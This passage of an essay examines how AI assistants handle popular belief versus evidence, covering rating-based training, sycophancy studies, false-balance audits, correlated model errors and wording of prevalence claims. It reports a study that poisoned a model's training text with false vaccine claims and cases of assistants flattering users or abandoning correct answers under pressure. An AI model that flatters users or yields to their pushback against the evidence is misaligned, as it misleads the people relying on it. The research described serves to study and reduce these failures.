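Frequency still matters on subjects that few documents cover. In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, Daniel Alber and colleagues replaced one in every 100,000 words or word fragments in a model's training text with false claims about vaccines, which took only about 2,000 fake articles. The model then produced about 5% more harmful medical content, but standard medical tests didn't reveal the problem. They deliberately poisoned a fairly small model, but a sincere group that publishes heavily on a neglected subject could have a similar effect.

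After learning to predict text, a model learns from ratings. People, or other AI models, compare two answers and choose the better one, and training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. In the standard mathematical model of this process, the effect on two competing answers is:

new odds = old odds × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

Here p is the share of raters who prefer the first answer, and β sets how strongly training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. Suppose the two answers start out equally likely and 60% of raters prefer the first. With β at 0.1, a common value in research, the odds of the first answer become 1.5 to the power of 10, or about 58 to 1. The model then gives that answer 98% of the time, and a user can't tell that 40% of raters preferred the other answer.

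Training a model on raters' judgments is an efficient way to teach it the truth if the raters have checked the facts, but it teaches the model their opinions if they reward what they already believe. Companies combine several training signals, but these can still go wrong. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI concluded that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the signals that limited this behavior.

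Repetition can also mislead assistants that search the web, because they may read the same claim on several pages. Jakob Schuster and colleagues (2026) gave 13 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, conflicting information from different kinds of source. The models preferred governments and newspapers to private individuals and social media, but repeating the claim from the less credible source could reverse this preference. Repetition adds no evidence if the pages copy one another, as in an informational cascade.

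Researchers disagree about how often chatbots mislead people by repeating widely published false claims. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 33% of its tests. The claims were spread by Pravda, a pro-Russian network that published 3.6 million articles in 2024. Maxim Alyukov and colleagues later tested four chatbots and found that only 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% cited the network's sites. They think the problem arises mostly on subjects where reliable sources have published little. NewsGuard built its prompts around claims it knew the network had spread, so its figure shows more about how vulnerable chatbots were than about what ordinary users saw. The two findings are compatible, since a claim that appears on a hundred sites has less influence when good sources have also covered it.

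Users bring popular views into conversations. In its 2025 Spec, OpenAI told the assistant to give the same facts however the user phrases an objective question, and not to change its stance merely to agree. Aaron Fanous and colleagues (2025) tested how three assistants responded when users challenged their answers on mathematics and medicine. The assistants changed their answers to match the user in 58% of cases. The change was from wrong to right in 44% of all cases and from right to wrong in 15%.

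If an assistant leans slightly towards what each user already thinks, and 57% of the users who ask about GM food believe it is unsafe, its answers taken together will lean towards that majority view. This would happen even though one user's opinion is hardly evidence of how common a view is, nobody gave the assistant a poll, and no answer mentions one.

### Estimating what the public thinks

An assistant needs accurate figures if it openly reports how common a view is. Researchers have mostly studied whether models can predict how people answer surveys. Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, summarises earlier work on climate opinion as finding only moderate accuracy, with biases between demographic groups.

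How accurately a model estimates a group's opinions depends on how researchers ask. Nicole Meister, Carlos Guestrin and Tatsunori Hashimoto (2025) compared two methods. In one, the model stated what share of the group would choose each answer. In the other, it answered repeatedly as if it were a member of the group, and the researchers counted the answers. Models were more accurate when they stated the shares, which is also what an assistant would normally do.

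Training on real surveys also helps models predict people's answers. Joseph Suh and colleagues (2025) trained models on the answers that different groups of Americans gave to 3,362 survey questions, which reduced the gap between predicted and real answers by up to 46% compared with other methods. The result is limited to Americans, who are unusually easy to study because pollsters question them so often.

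The figure a model learns for how common a view is can go out of date. For example, a model trained in 2017 would probably have kept describing the belief that GM food is worse for health as a minority view in America, even after the 2019 poll found that a majority held it. When there is a recent poll, an assistant with web access can look up the figure, its date and the poll's wording. When nobody has run a poll, the model's estimate is a prediction, which users could easily mistake for a measurement.

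### Tests of what assistants do

Chatbots often presented scientific and unscientific claims as comparable in an audit of health answers that Nicholas Tiller and colleagues published in *BMJ Open* in 2026. The researchers put ten questions on each of five subjects to the February 2025 versions of five chatbots, including ChatGPT: cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. They rated 49.6% of the 250 answers as problematic (30% somewhat and 19.6% highly), and this false balance was a main reason. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer, which have been studied extensively and are covered by a lot of public advice based on that research.

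The researchers designed their prompts to strain the models, so the audit does not show that half of all health answers from chatbots are bad. A question that presses for unproven treatments is more likely to get a list of them than an ordinary question about cancer. The audit is also nearly two years old, and OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. Still, people ask leading questions about their health, so the answers show a real weakness in the chatbots of early 2025.

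Cheon tested for false balance by checking whether models retreat from settled science when a user expresses doubt. The test used three small open models and questions about climate change, vaccine safety and evolution. Some questions were about established facts, and others presented a common myth as the user's own belief, which a good answer would correct. Cheon paired each question with four kinds of user comment: neutral, worried, mildly sceptical and strongly sceptical. The models gave 135,000 answers to single messages, and a further test used five messages of increasing scepticism.

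None of the models retreated to false balance in answer to a single message. On climate change, one of them, Llama, used nearly three times as many phrases asserting the scientific consensus when the user was strongly sceptical as when the user was neutral:

| Model | Change in assertive phrases when one message expresses strong doubt | Change in assertiveness from the first to the fifth sceptical message |
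|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.119 | −0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.054 | −0.22 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.002 | +0.17 |

(All figures are for climate change, and the two columns use different scales.)

Counting phrases is a crude way to measure how firm a position is, since a model can write "scientists agree" more often without becoming firmer. Cheon therefore had a separate judge compare pairs of Llama's answers. The judge rated the answer to the sceptic more assertive in 63.6% of pairs, against 50% expected by chance. This supports the result but suggests the shift is modest. A judge that scored each answer from 0 to 3 found almost no change, because nearly all the answers already stated the consensus clearly and contained little false balance.

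The exceptions are more worrying. When the user was sceptical, Llama's rebuttals of climate myths became more assertive by 0.133, but its rebuttals of vaccine myths became less assertive by 0.050. The drop is small, and Qwen's answers on vaccines held up about as well as its answers on climate. In longer conversations about climate change, Llama's statements of fact weakened by 0.38 while its corrections of myths strengthened by 0.50. The table shows only a slight drop because it averages the two. An assistant could therefore pass a single-message test and still give way to a persistent user.

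Cheon also examined the models' internal activity to see why they differed. A simple classifier separated neutral from strongly sceptical messages perfectly using activity inside Llama and Qwen, but was right only 72% of the time for Mistral. Cheon concludes that Mistral seemed steady because it largely failed to register the user's doubt, not because it resisted it. This is possible, but the evidence is thin. The confidence intervals imply that the classifier was tested on only about 50 examples per model. A score of 72% is also better than chance, and Mistral did react when the doubt continued for five messages. Cheon altered Llama's activity to test whether it played a causal role, but the result was not statistically conclusive.

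The companies have run larger tests on more capable models, mostly about politics. In October 2025 OpenAI tested its models on about 500 prompts covering 100 topics. One fault it looked for was covering one side more fully than another on issues with several legitimate perspectives. It reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than earlier ones, and that fewer than 0.01% of real ChatGPT answers showed signs of political bias.

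In November 2025 Anthropic published a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts, in which each pair asked for similar help from opposing political positions. It scored models on whether they gave both requests equally good answers:

| Model | Even-handed pairs |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

These tests are useful for finding favouritism, but treating two sides alike is right only when their cases are comparable. If one user asked for an essay arguing that vaccines are linked to autism and another asked for an essay arguing that they aren't, a model that made both equally persuasive would do well on even-handedness and might give both users what they asked for. But if a third user asked whether the link was real, presenting the two sides as equally strong would be false balance. AI models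 also graded the responses in both companies' tests, and they may share some of the blind spots they were supposed to find.

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) also announced, in March 2026, a suite of tests that measures how well models follow OpenAI's rulebook, the Model Spec. Even a perfect score wouldn't settle how much attention an assistant should give to a view's acceptance and how much to its evidence when the two conflict, because grading a response requires already having a right answer to compare it with.

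No published test of the newest models seems to vary how common a view is separately from how strong its evidence is. Such a test could give a model invented surveys and studies on an unfamiliar question, such as whether a fictional plant extract relieves headaches. If support in the surveys rose from 20% to 80% while the studies stayed the same, an assistant that distinguished popularity from evidence would change only what it said about public opinion.

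### When several assistants agree

A cautious user might put the same question to several assistants and trust the answer if they all agree. This only shows that the answer is common among a very small group of assistants, which are far from independent. Companies train their models on much of the same text, sometimes on one another's outputs, and reward them for similar kinds of answer.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test results, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would do so a third of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

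The effect on a user's confidence can be large. Suppose each of two assistants is wrong on 10% of four-option questions. If their errors were unrelated, they would agree on the same wrong answer about once in 300 questions. Now suppose instead that when one is wrong the other is also wrong half the time, and that they then choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. They would agree on a wrong answer in 3% of cases, or nine times as often. (The figure of one half is invented, and the true one will depend on the questions.)

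When two assistants agree on an answer, that is still some evidence that it is right, since they agree on right answers far more often than on wrong ones. But this evidence is weakest when a mistake is widespread in the text they learned from. Users are also most likely to share such a mistake, and least likely to question an answer that repeats it.

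## The arguments for reporting support alone and for reporting both

An assistant asked whether GM food is safe could report only the evidence, or it could also report how many scientists and how many members of the public think the food is safe. There is a reasonable argument for each approach, and the two differ mainly over whether users can rely on the assistant's reading of the evidence.

### The case for reporting support alone

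The argument for leaving out the numbers goes like this:

1. An answer should contain what bears on the question.
2. Once somebody has assessed the evidence for a claim, the number of people who believe it adds nothing.
3. People who learn the number tend to move towards the majority anyway.
4. So an assistant that has assessed the evidence should leave the number out.

It is hard to object to giving people what bears on their question, but the wording of a question often leaves out its purpose. Someone who asks whether GM food is safe may be planning a dinner and also need to know what her guests think. She can ask about that separately, though, so this is only a small problem for the argument.

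The more important claim is that the number adds nothing. John Stuart Mill came close to this claim when he called other people's opinions "second-hand evidence", which should mainly prompt a thinker to look for the reasons behind them. Kelly replies that thinkers make mistakes too, and that other people's judgements can reveal them even to the most accurate member of a group.

Another problem with the argument is that the user hasn't read the studies, even if the assistant has. For her, the assistant's verdict is second-hand evidence, just like a toxicologist's, so she has no obvious reason to listen to the assistant and ignore the toxicologists.

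A defender of the argument can answer that the assistant should take the toxicologists' opinions into account for the user. If most of them disagree with its reading of the studies, it can lower its stated confidence from "very likely" to "probably" without mentioning them. In principle the user loses nothing, because the stated confidence already reflects how many toxicologists disagree. But she can't tell whether the assistant made the adjustment, or made it correctly.

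The remaining premise, that people move towards the majority anyway, is true, but the experiments on opinion polls suggest the effect is usually small. Some movement is also reasonable when the majority is well informed, and harm comes only when people move further than the number justifies.

Courts sometimes withhold information for a similar reason. Goldman notes in *Experts* that American judges decide whether to admit scientific testimony on the assumption that any expert who testifies is likely to influence jurors. But lawyers on both sides know what the judge kept out and can appeal, whereas a user doesn't know what an assistant has left out.

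### The case for reporting both

The opposing argument starts from the assistant's mistakes:

1. The assistant's assessment of the evidence can be wrong.
2. Users often can't check it.
3. If most experts or most of the public disagree with the assistant, that is a warning users would want.
4. So an assistant that hides the disagreement asks users to trust it blindly.

*Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026) gave 19 models claims and evidence about climate change, then had simulated users dispute the evidence. Models that judged the evidence correctly in a neutral conversation sometimes misjudged it under pressure.

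Most users also can't check the assessment. The National Academies' committee examined almost 900 publications on GM crops, and few people could do the same even if they had the time.

Users may not realise there is anything to check. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) argues that people can easily take a language model's advice for the voice of neutral reason or "the scientific consensus". Suppose an assistant in 1988 had read Barry Marshall's trial and told a patient that the evidence now favoured treating ulcers with antibiotics. The assistant would have been right about the evidence, but the patient would probably have assumed, wrongly, that doctors agreed, and been baffled when her own doctor prescribed an acid reducer.

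The weakest premise is that disagreement is a useful warning. If the group knows little about the subject, its disagreement may be noise. Suppose an assistant answers 1,000 factual questions and gets 50 wrong. The following numbers are invented, but they show how much depends on who is disagreeing:

| Who disagrees with the assistant | Among its 50 wrong answers | Among its 950 right answers | Share of warnings that are deserved |
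|---|---|---|---|
| Most of the public | 30 | 285 | 10% |
| Most experts | 30 | 19 | 61% |

Both groups object to the same number of wrong answers. But the public also objects to 30% of the right ones, so nine in ten of its objections are false alarms. A user who saw all 315 objections would soon learn to ignore them, or would lose confidence in hundreds of correct answers. The experts object to only 2% of the right answers, so when they object, the chance that the assistant is wrong rises from 5% to 61%.

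In this example, public disagreement still raises the probability that the answer is wrong from 5% to about 10%. It would be uninformative only if the public disagreed with right and wrong answers equally often. Expert disagreement would be a less useful warning than the table implies if the assistant had learned its mistakes from the experts, since they would then agree with its wrong answers.

"Blind trust" is too strong a phrase if the assistant describes its evidence and links to it. But a user can find a survey of toxicologists and read the result in a minute, which is much easier than checking how the assistant interpreted the studies. This is a good reason to report expert agreement and a much weaker reason to report public opinion.

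### Experts by default, the public on request

A natural compromise is for the assistant to describe the evidence and how much experts agree, and to report public opinion only when the user asks. The assistant then has to decide who counts as an expert, and that choice can determine its answer.

Bite-mark analysis is a case where this went badly. Saks, Albright and colleagues (2016), in *Forensic bitemark identification*, explain that until 1974 forensic dentists identified disaster victims from their teeth but did not try to identify a biter from marks on skin. They thought it too difficult, because skin stretches and a bite mark shows only a few teeth. In a California murder case decided in 1975, three dentists made an exception for an unusually clear bite on a victim's nose, and the court accepted their testimony.

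Other courts followed. Many American courts at the time used a 1923 rule that admitted a scientific technique if it had gained "general acceptance" in its field, which is a test of expert agreement. Giannelli (2017), in *Forensic Science*, quotes the legal scholar Michael Saks, who objected that "the field may consist of nonsense" and that the rule could not keep out astrology. Saks also thinks the courts' approval persuaded forensic dentists, despite their doubts, that they could identify biters. Because the courts and the dentists relied on each other, neither group's confidence added much to the other's.

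In 1993 the Supreme Court told federal judges to look first at whether anyone had tested a technique. Judges went on admitting bite-mark evidence, and DNA evidence later cleared several people convicted partly on such testimony. NIST (2022), the US government's standards institute, reviewed more than 400 publications and found that the data did not support the field's three basic premises: that people's front teeth are unique, that skin records their pattern accurately, and that examiners can analyse the pattern reliably. In one study, examiners often disagreed about whether an injury was a bite at all. The institute made only minor changes when it finalised the review, according to NIST (2023).

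Some forensic dentists objected that the institute should have consulted more of them. AAFS's *Forensic Odontology Response to the NIST Report and CIFS Video* argues that the institute could have avoided some of its broad conclusions by inviting a few dental experts to comment on the main findings. The institute had, however, included forensic dentists in a meeting that informed the review. The American Bar Association's *Once Bitten, Courts Aren't Shy About Using Bitemark Testimony* reports that appeals courts have treated the bite-mark examiners' own professional board as an authority on whether their technique is generally accepted.

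An assistant that counted only bite-mark examiners would therefore have reported strong agreement that the method works. If it had also counted statisticians and anatomists, it would probably have reported a serious dispute.

Agreement can be high in any field whose members select one another. Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement, because senior members of a field certify trainees who have learned its methods and accept its basic claims. Suppose half the students entering a field believe in its central method and half doubt it. If 90% of the believers qualify and only 10% of the doubters do, 90% of the qualified members will believe in the method, whether or not it works.

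Good fields also select their members, so that can't be a reason to dismiss every field that does. Biology departments rarely hire creationists, which makes a survey of biologists better. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, accepts that agreement among experts is evidence, but argues that laypeople can't judge whether it is independent enough. Scientists constantly have to rely on one another, and knowing when they do so too much takes detailed knowledge of the field. People who deny climate change accuse climate scientists of groupthink, and a layperson who hears the same accusation against bite-mark examiners can't easily tell which accusation is fair.

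A group's track record helps people judge its expertise more than a list of its members does. Goldman gives the example of an eclipse prediction, which only an expert can make but anyone in the right place can check on the day. Climate scientists have also published forecasts that others could later compare with measured temperatures. Bite-mark examiners did poorly when researchers tested them. An assistant that reports expert agreement should therefore name the group and mention any such tests.

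A smaller drawback of reporting public opinion only on request is that people don't always know to ask. The young men in the Saudi experiment thought they knew what other men believed about women working, but they were wrong. If a user's plans depend on what others think, the assistant may need to raise the subject itself.

### Five kinds of question

How much a number adds depends on the kind of question:

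| Kind of question | Example | What the number of people who hold a view adds |
|---|---|---|
| Settled fact | Do vaccines cause autism? | Almost nothing, though it may explain why the user is asking |
| Open empirical question | Would a higher minimum wage cost jobs? | Expert opinion shows how open the question is, and public opinion adds little |
| Moral question | Is euthanasia wrong? | Philosophers disagree |
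| Taste | Is this film worth seeing? | A rough prediction of whether the user will enjoy it |
| Convention | Should I tip in Tokyo? | Most of the answer |

Visitors to Japan shouldn't tip, almost entirely because few people there do. Word meanings depend on common practice in the same way. "Nonplussed" traditionally means bewildered, but many Americans use it to mean unbothered. A writer who wants to be understood needs to know how her readers use the word, and the traditional definition won't help her if most of them have never heard it. Usage among English speakers in general may also be a poor guide to theirs.

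Even here, prevalence isn't the only thing that matters. A common custom can be unkind, and people may follow a custom that most of them privately dislike, as with drinking among Princeton students.

On matters of taste, knowing how many people like a song or film helps predict whether a stranger will like it, but the opinions of people with tastes similar to the stranger's predict this better. Sales and downloads are less useful than they look, since some people chose the song or film only because others had.

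Assistants already treat settled questions differently from others. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) asked several of them about climate change and scored their positions from 0 to 10, where 10 matched the scientific consensus. When the user revealed nothing about herself, every assistant scored at least 9.6. For four of them, the average scores with a strong sceptic and with someone who strongly accepted the evidence differed by less than 0.2. Grok moved away from the consensus to accommodate sceptics. On Nazism, a settled moral question, no assistant refused to reply and all scored at least 9.7.

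Someone still has to decide which questions are settled. In 1980 nearly any specialist would have said the cause of ulcers was settled, and in February 2020 some newspapers treated the origin of COVID-19 as settled too. If an assistant decides by checking whether experts agree, their agreement has already shaped the answer, and the user ought to know that.

When a question is only partly factual, as with labels on GM food, an assistant can answer the factual part firmly and leave the rest open.

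### Majority opinion in ethics

A majority can be wrong about ethics, since majorities in many societies have approved of slavery. Taliaferro (2010) says that the majority could determine what is right only under special assumptions, such as that "right" means what a society approves of, or that God would not let most people fall into error. He suggests more modestly that if the vast majority of a society believes something, that may be a reason to consider whether it is true.

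Some philosophers accept a version of the assumption about society. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement*, certain relativists think that what makes a moral claim true can depend on the speaker's cultural or social group. A survey of the group might then be good evidence about the claim. But if the group's approval made a moral claim true, someone who opposed slavery in a society that approved of it would have been mistaken, and few people will accept that.

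If moral truth doesn't depend on approval, majority opinion is evidence only if people tend to be right about morality and make their mistakes fairly independently. Both are hard to show. We can't check whether euthanasia is wrong as we can check an eclipse prediction, by waiting to see what happens. People also get many of their moral views from their parents, their religion or their interests. Agreement between societies that have had little contact is stronger evidence, but it may have an explanation unrelated to truth. Kelly imagines a world in which everyone is born believing in God because the belief helped their ancestors survive. Some widespread moral beliefs may have a similar origin.

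Asking moral philosophers instead doesn't avoid the problem. Peter Singer argues that people in rich countries should give far more to charity than most of them do. As Sherman points out in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, Singer's views are much less popular with the public than with academics. His views are part of a serious debate if philosophers have special competence in ethics, but if they don't, an assistant that judged views by how common they are might leave his out as too marginal.

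The existence of disagreement may matter more than which side is larger. In *The epistemology of moral disagreement*, Cosker-Rowland (2017) examines what the conciliatory view implies for ethics. On this view, people should revise their beliefs when someone equally well placed to judge disagrees. If that is right, a person who is certain that euthanasia is wrong has a reason for doubt when she learns that many thoughtful people disagree. Her reason is much the same whether those people make up 40% or 60% of the public. An assistant can give her that reason by presenting their arguments well, without a percentage.

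A majority has a clearer role in deciding what the law should be. A parliament that legalises euthanasia with the support of 70% of voters has a better claim to be acting for them than one that does so with 20%, but the support doesn't show that euthanasia is right. So a poll is more relevant to "Should my country legalise euthanasia?" than to "Is euthanasia wrong?", though many people think that some rights should not depend on a vote.

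However, the assistant doesn't need a poll to be fair to both sides. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 7,434 Americans rate AI answers on 20 political issues that depend on values, such as abortion and gun control. Answers that gave each side one short paragraph, however many people were on it, most often came closest to the highest approval that both sides could share. On average, the two sides' approval of these answers differed by less than 5%, and their approval was less than 10% lower than that of answers that took the reader's side. Stray and colleagues note that some people may prefer approval in proportion to each side's numbers, but they don't treat the distribution of public opinion as neutral in itself.

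When public opinion is relevant to a policy, a deliberative poll can be more informative than an ordinary one. The organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the issue in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again. The second result is closer to what the public would think if it had time to study the subject, though it still depends on who wrote the briefing materials.

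### One assistant and very many users

An assistant that reports how popular a view is to hundreds of millions of people could entrench the view. In Rothschild and Malhotra's experiment, each extra point of reported public support for a policy added about 0.135 points of real support. Suppose people believe that 50% of the public supports a policy, and assistants tell them all that the true figure is 60%. Support rises by 1.35 points. The next report is therefore higher and adds another 0.18 points, and so on. The total gain is:

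10 × 0.135/(1 − 0.135) = 1.6 points

For undecided people, the effect was about 0.31 points per point, and the same calculation gives about 4.5 points. That is enough to decide a close referendum, but not to turn a small majority into a consensus. These figures are probably too high, because the calculation depends on everyone hearing every report and on the effect lasting.

If assistants leave out public opinion, people guess at it, and their guesses are often wrong in the same direction. A false impression of what most people think can then last longer than if assistants had reported an accurate poll.

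The other danger is that an assistant imposes its own assessment of the evidence. Suppose people get their answers from a hundred unrelated sources, each right 95% of the time. Different people are wrong about different things, so the majority is almost always right and can correct the rest. If everyone relies on one assistant that is also right 95% of the time, each person is wrong just as often, but they are all wrong about the same things, so nobody is left to notice the errors.

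Real sources were never that independent, as the textbooks on ulcers show, and a company can correct an assistant's mistake for everyone at once. But the company first has to learn of the mistake, which is more likely if some users know that experts disagree.

Having several companies may not help much. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) recruited 4,088 Americans. Most discussed policy proposals with one of six leading models, while the rest chatted about travel. About 44% of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. The six models moved people's views in very similar ways, and no difference between them was statistically significant.

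Somewhat reassuringly, people's views tended to shift in the same direction as in earlier deliberative polls on the same proposals, which suggests that the shifts didn't simply reflect bias in the models. Views also became slightly more spread out after the conversations, whereas they had become less spread out in the deliberative polls. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, but the study didn't test this.

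Stray and colleagues think it would be worse to give each political camp its own assistant, even though doing so could reduce the danger of shared mistakes. They would rather have sources that people on both sides trust than rival ones that each side trusts alone. If they are right, a few assistants will keep answering most people's questions and will need some outside check on their judgement.

The imposed assessment looks like the larger of the two dangers for factual questions. In the British persuasion experiments, facts and evidence moved people more than appeals to what others think, so a mistaken account of the evidence will probably do more damage than a poll figure. Reporting where experts disagree is an easy way to protect against it. A poll of the public protects much less on such questions, and it slightly increases the risk of entrenching a popular mistake. The comparison changes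 for policy questions, because the assistant has no better claim than the voters to decide what they should want.

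## How to state prevalence without implying that it is correct

If users ask whether GM food is safe and an assistant replies only that most Americans think it isn't, many would conclude that it probably isn't. The philosopher Paul Grice explained how listeners draw such conclusions in lectures in 1967. He used the term "implicature" for what a speaker suggests beyond the literal meaning of the words. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and she says that she has to work. Alan understands that she isn't going, because otherwise her reply would have nothing to do with his question. Grice thought that people expect each other to follow a few maxims in conversation, such as being relevant and as informative as the conversation requires.

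A user who asked about GM food can reason in the same way:

1. I asked whether the food is safe, and the assistant told me what most people think.
2. That is relevant to my question only if most people's opinion is some guide to the answer.
3. If the assistant knew of better evidence against the majority, it would have mentioned it.
4. So it must think the majority is probably right.

If the user had asked what Americans think of GM food, the same reply would not imply that the common view is correct. So whether a sentence about prevalence misleads depends on the question as well as the wording.

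A true remark can also mislead because it is unnecessary. *Conversational Implicatures* (2025) discusses Grice's example of a man who says that a friend is doing well at his new job in a bank, likes his colleagues and "hasn't been to prison yet". The listener begins to wonder whether the friend is honest. Similarly, if an assistant explains that vaccines don't cause autism and then adds that many parents remain concerned, a reader may wonder whether the parents know something.

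A user only has to treat a reply as a cooperative answer to infer that the common view it reports is correct. This doesn't depend on whether a language model means anything by what it writes, which is debatable. *Implicature in Interaction* (2025) describes implicature as important in practice to how people communicate with AI systems.

Speakers can cancel an implicature by adding a few words. "Some athletes smoke" suggests that not all do, but a speaker can add "indeed, all do" without contradiction. An assistant can likewise say that most Americans think GM food is unsafe but that the evidence doesn't support this view. This shows that the assistant isn't endorsing the majority, but a reader can still treat the view's popularity as evidence for it.

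In *Social Prevalence Is Rationally Integrated in Belief Updating*, Orticio, Martí and Kidd (2022) found that people rate a statement as more likely to be true when they learn that more people believe it than they had guessed, even if it is false. In two experiments, Americans rated how likely various statements were to be true, such as that masks harm the people who wear them, and guessed how many people believed each one. They then saw how many of ten survey respondents supposedly believed it. For half the statements, the researchers made this share about 40 percentage points higher than the participant's guess. Participants then rated those statements as 5.4 points more likely to be true in the first experiment and 6.6 points in the second. When the share matched their guess, the ratings rose by only 0.5 and 1.2 points.

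In the second experiment, the researchers told participants to memorise the numbers for a quiz, which gave the numbers a purpose other than supporting the statements. The effect was just as large, so implicature can't be the whole explanation. An assistant needs to cancel the implicature and also give readers better evidence than the number of people who agree.

### Loaded words

Some common words convey both how many people hold a view and whether it is a good one. In *Normality*, Bear and Knobe tested the word "normal" by asking 92 people about 20 quantities, such as hours of television a day. Some estimated the average amount, others gave the ideal, and the rest gave the normal amount. People thought the average was four hours of television a day but the normal amount was about three. For 14 of the 20 quantities, the normal amount fell between the average and the ideal.

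Bear and Knobe didn't test "mainstream", but it probably has a similar double meaning. *Norm nudging* criticises this kind of ambiguity in research on influencing behaviour, where "norm" can mean what people commonly do, what they find acceptable or what they consider moral. Eriksson, Strimling and Coultas (2015) found that people also tend to confuse what is common with what is morally required when recalling what they have read.

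| Word | What it leaves vague | What it can suggest | Plain replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widely believed | Who believes it, and how many | That the belief is well founded or, as in "it is widely believed that bats are blind", that it is wrong | "In 2014, 57% of US adults called GM food unsafe" |
| Controversial | Whether experts disagree or only the public does | That the evidence is mixed | "Most scientists think it is safe, but most of the public doesn't" |
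| Mainstream | Which group accepts it, and when | That it is sensible | "In 1980, most specialists blamed ulcers on stress and acid" |
| Fringe | How few people accept it | That it isn't worth considering | "Few specialists accept it, and trials have found no effect" |

"Fringe" can be replaced with two separate claims, that few people hold the view and that the evidence for it is weak, because sometimes only the first is true. In 1984 few specialists thought that bacteria caused ulcers, but Marshall and Warren already had promising evidence. Calling the idea fringe would have unfairly implied that it had little support.

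"Controversial" is probably the most misleading of the four. The Associated Press stylebook calls it "an overused word", according to The Hill's *How the AP Stylebook censors ‘pro-life’ and other conservative words*, because most issues that reporters describe this way are obviously controversial. More seriously, the word doesn't show who disagrees. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes an experiment by Julia Corbett and Jessica Durfee in which news stories made climate science seem less certain to readers when they mentioned disagreement among scientists, and more certain when they put the findings in context. If an assistant calls vaccines controversial because some parents object to them, readers may well think that scientists are divided.

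### What to mention, and in what order

A writer can also imply something by leaving out how common a view is. If an assistant usually mentions when experts agree, a regular user may take its silence on some question as a sign that they don't. It should therefore report expert agreement fairly consistently.

Readers can weigh a number sensibly if they know whose opinions it counts and how reliable those people are. Hornikx, Harris and Boekema (2017), in *How many laypeople holding a popular opinion are needed*, asked 146 Dutch people how many laypeople it would take to outweigh one expert. In one scenario, a professor of marketing who was right 80% of the time said that banning cars from a street would bring in more shoppers. Road workers who were each right 52.5% of the time disagreed. If all the opinions are independent, Bayes's theorem gives this number:

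log(0.8/0.2) ÷ log(0.525/0.475) = 13.9

So 14 road workers would be enough. Participants asked for more laypeople when the expert was more reliable and fewer when the laypeople were more reliable. Across 25 combinations of reliability, the theorem explained 54% of the variation in their average answers.

Pollsters can rarely say how often their respondents are right. When an assistant reports how common a view is, it can at least name the group that holds it and mention that group's track record, instead of writing only "experts say."

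For most questions, an AI should give the evidence before saying how common a view is. Orticio and colleagues found that people who were less certain beforehand changed their views more when they learned that a belief was common. A reader who already knows the evidence will therefore probably rely less on the number. This support is indirect, because the study did not vary the order. In Koehler's experiment on economists' opinions, showing the percentages before or after the comments made no difference. If the user asked what people think, the number should come first because it is the answer.

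Explaining why a view is popular can also help, especially if its supporters rely on the same source. In *How Convincing Is a Crowd?*, Alister, Ransom and colleagues (2025) showed 78 Americans four social media posts about each of 60 claims. People's beliefs shifted towards the shared view when all four posts agreed, but changed very little when the posts were split two against two. For most people, it made little difference whether the four agreeing posts cited four sources or one, even though the posts made this clear.

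An assistant therefore can't count on readers to discount a common view when the people who hold it got it from the same source. If a user mentions that many parents think the measles vaccine causes autism, the assistant can explain that the fear spread largely because of one 1998 paper, which *The Lancet* retracted in 2010. But the assistant needs evidence for such an explanation. If it guesses that people hold a view out of fear or ignorance, it will be wrong about many of them and may insult the user.

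How much space each view gets also affects readers. In the experiment by Alister and colleagues, the four agreeing posts gave essentially the same reason in different words, so they persuaded people without adding arguments. The Decision Lab's *When “What We See” Becomes “What Most People Do”* summarises experiments in which people tended to follow the behaviour they saw most often, even when fewer people were doing it. An assistant that spends three paragraphs on a rare view can easily make it seem common. It should say how opinion is divided, then give each view the space it needs to be explained clearly.

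### Four model answers

Suppose a user says that her family refuses to eat GM food and asks whether it is really dangerous. Researchers largely agree on the answer, but the public is split. A good reply would be:

> Probably not. The US National Academies reviewed almost 900 publications in 2016 and found no good evidence that the GM crops then on sale were riskier to eat than ordinary ones, though subtle long-term effects would be hard to detect. In a 2014 survey of a large scientific society, 88% of members called GM food safe. But your family's view is common. In a similar survey that year, 57% of US adults called GM food unsafe.

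The verdict and the evidence come first, and both surveys have a date and a named group. Public opinion is relevant only because the user mentioned her family, so it comes last, where she is unlikely to mistake it for a reason. The reply doesn't speculate about her family's motives. This would be a poor version:

> GM food is controversial. Most Americans consider it unsafe, while many scientists disagree.

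Both sentences are true, but they create a false balance. "Many scientists" could mean a small minority, and the reply leaves out the evidence.

Economists are divided about whether a higher minimum wage costs jobs, and an assistant should say so:

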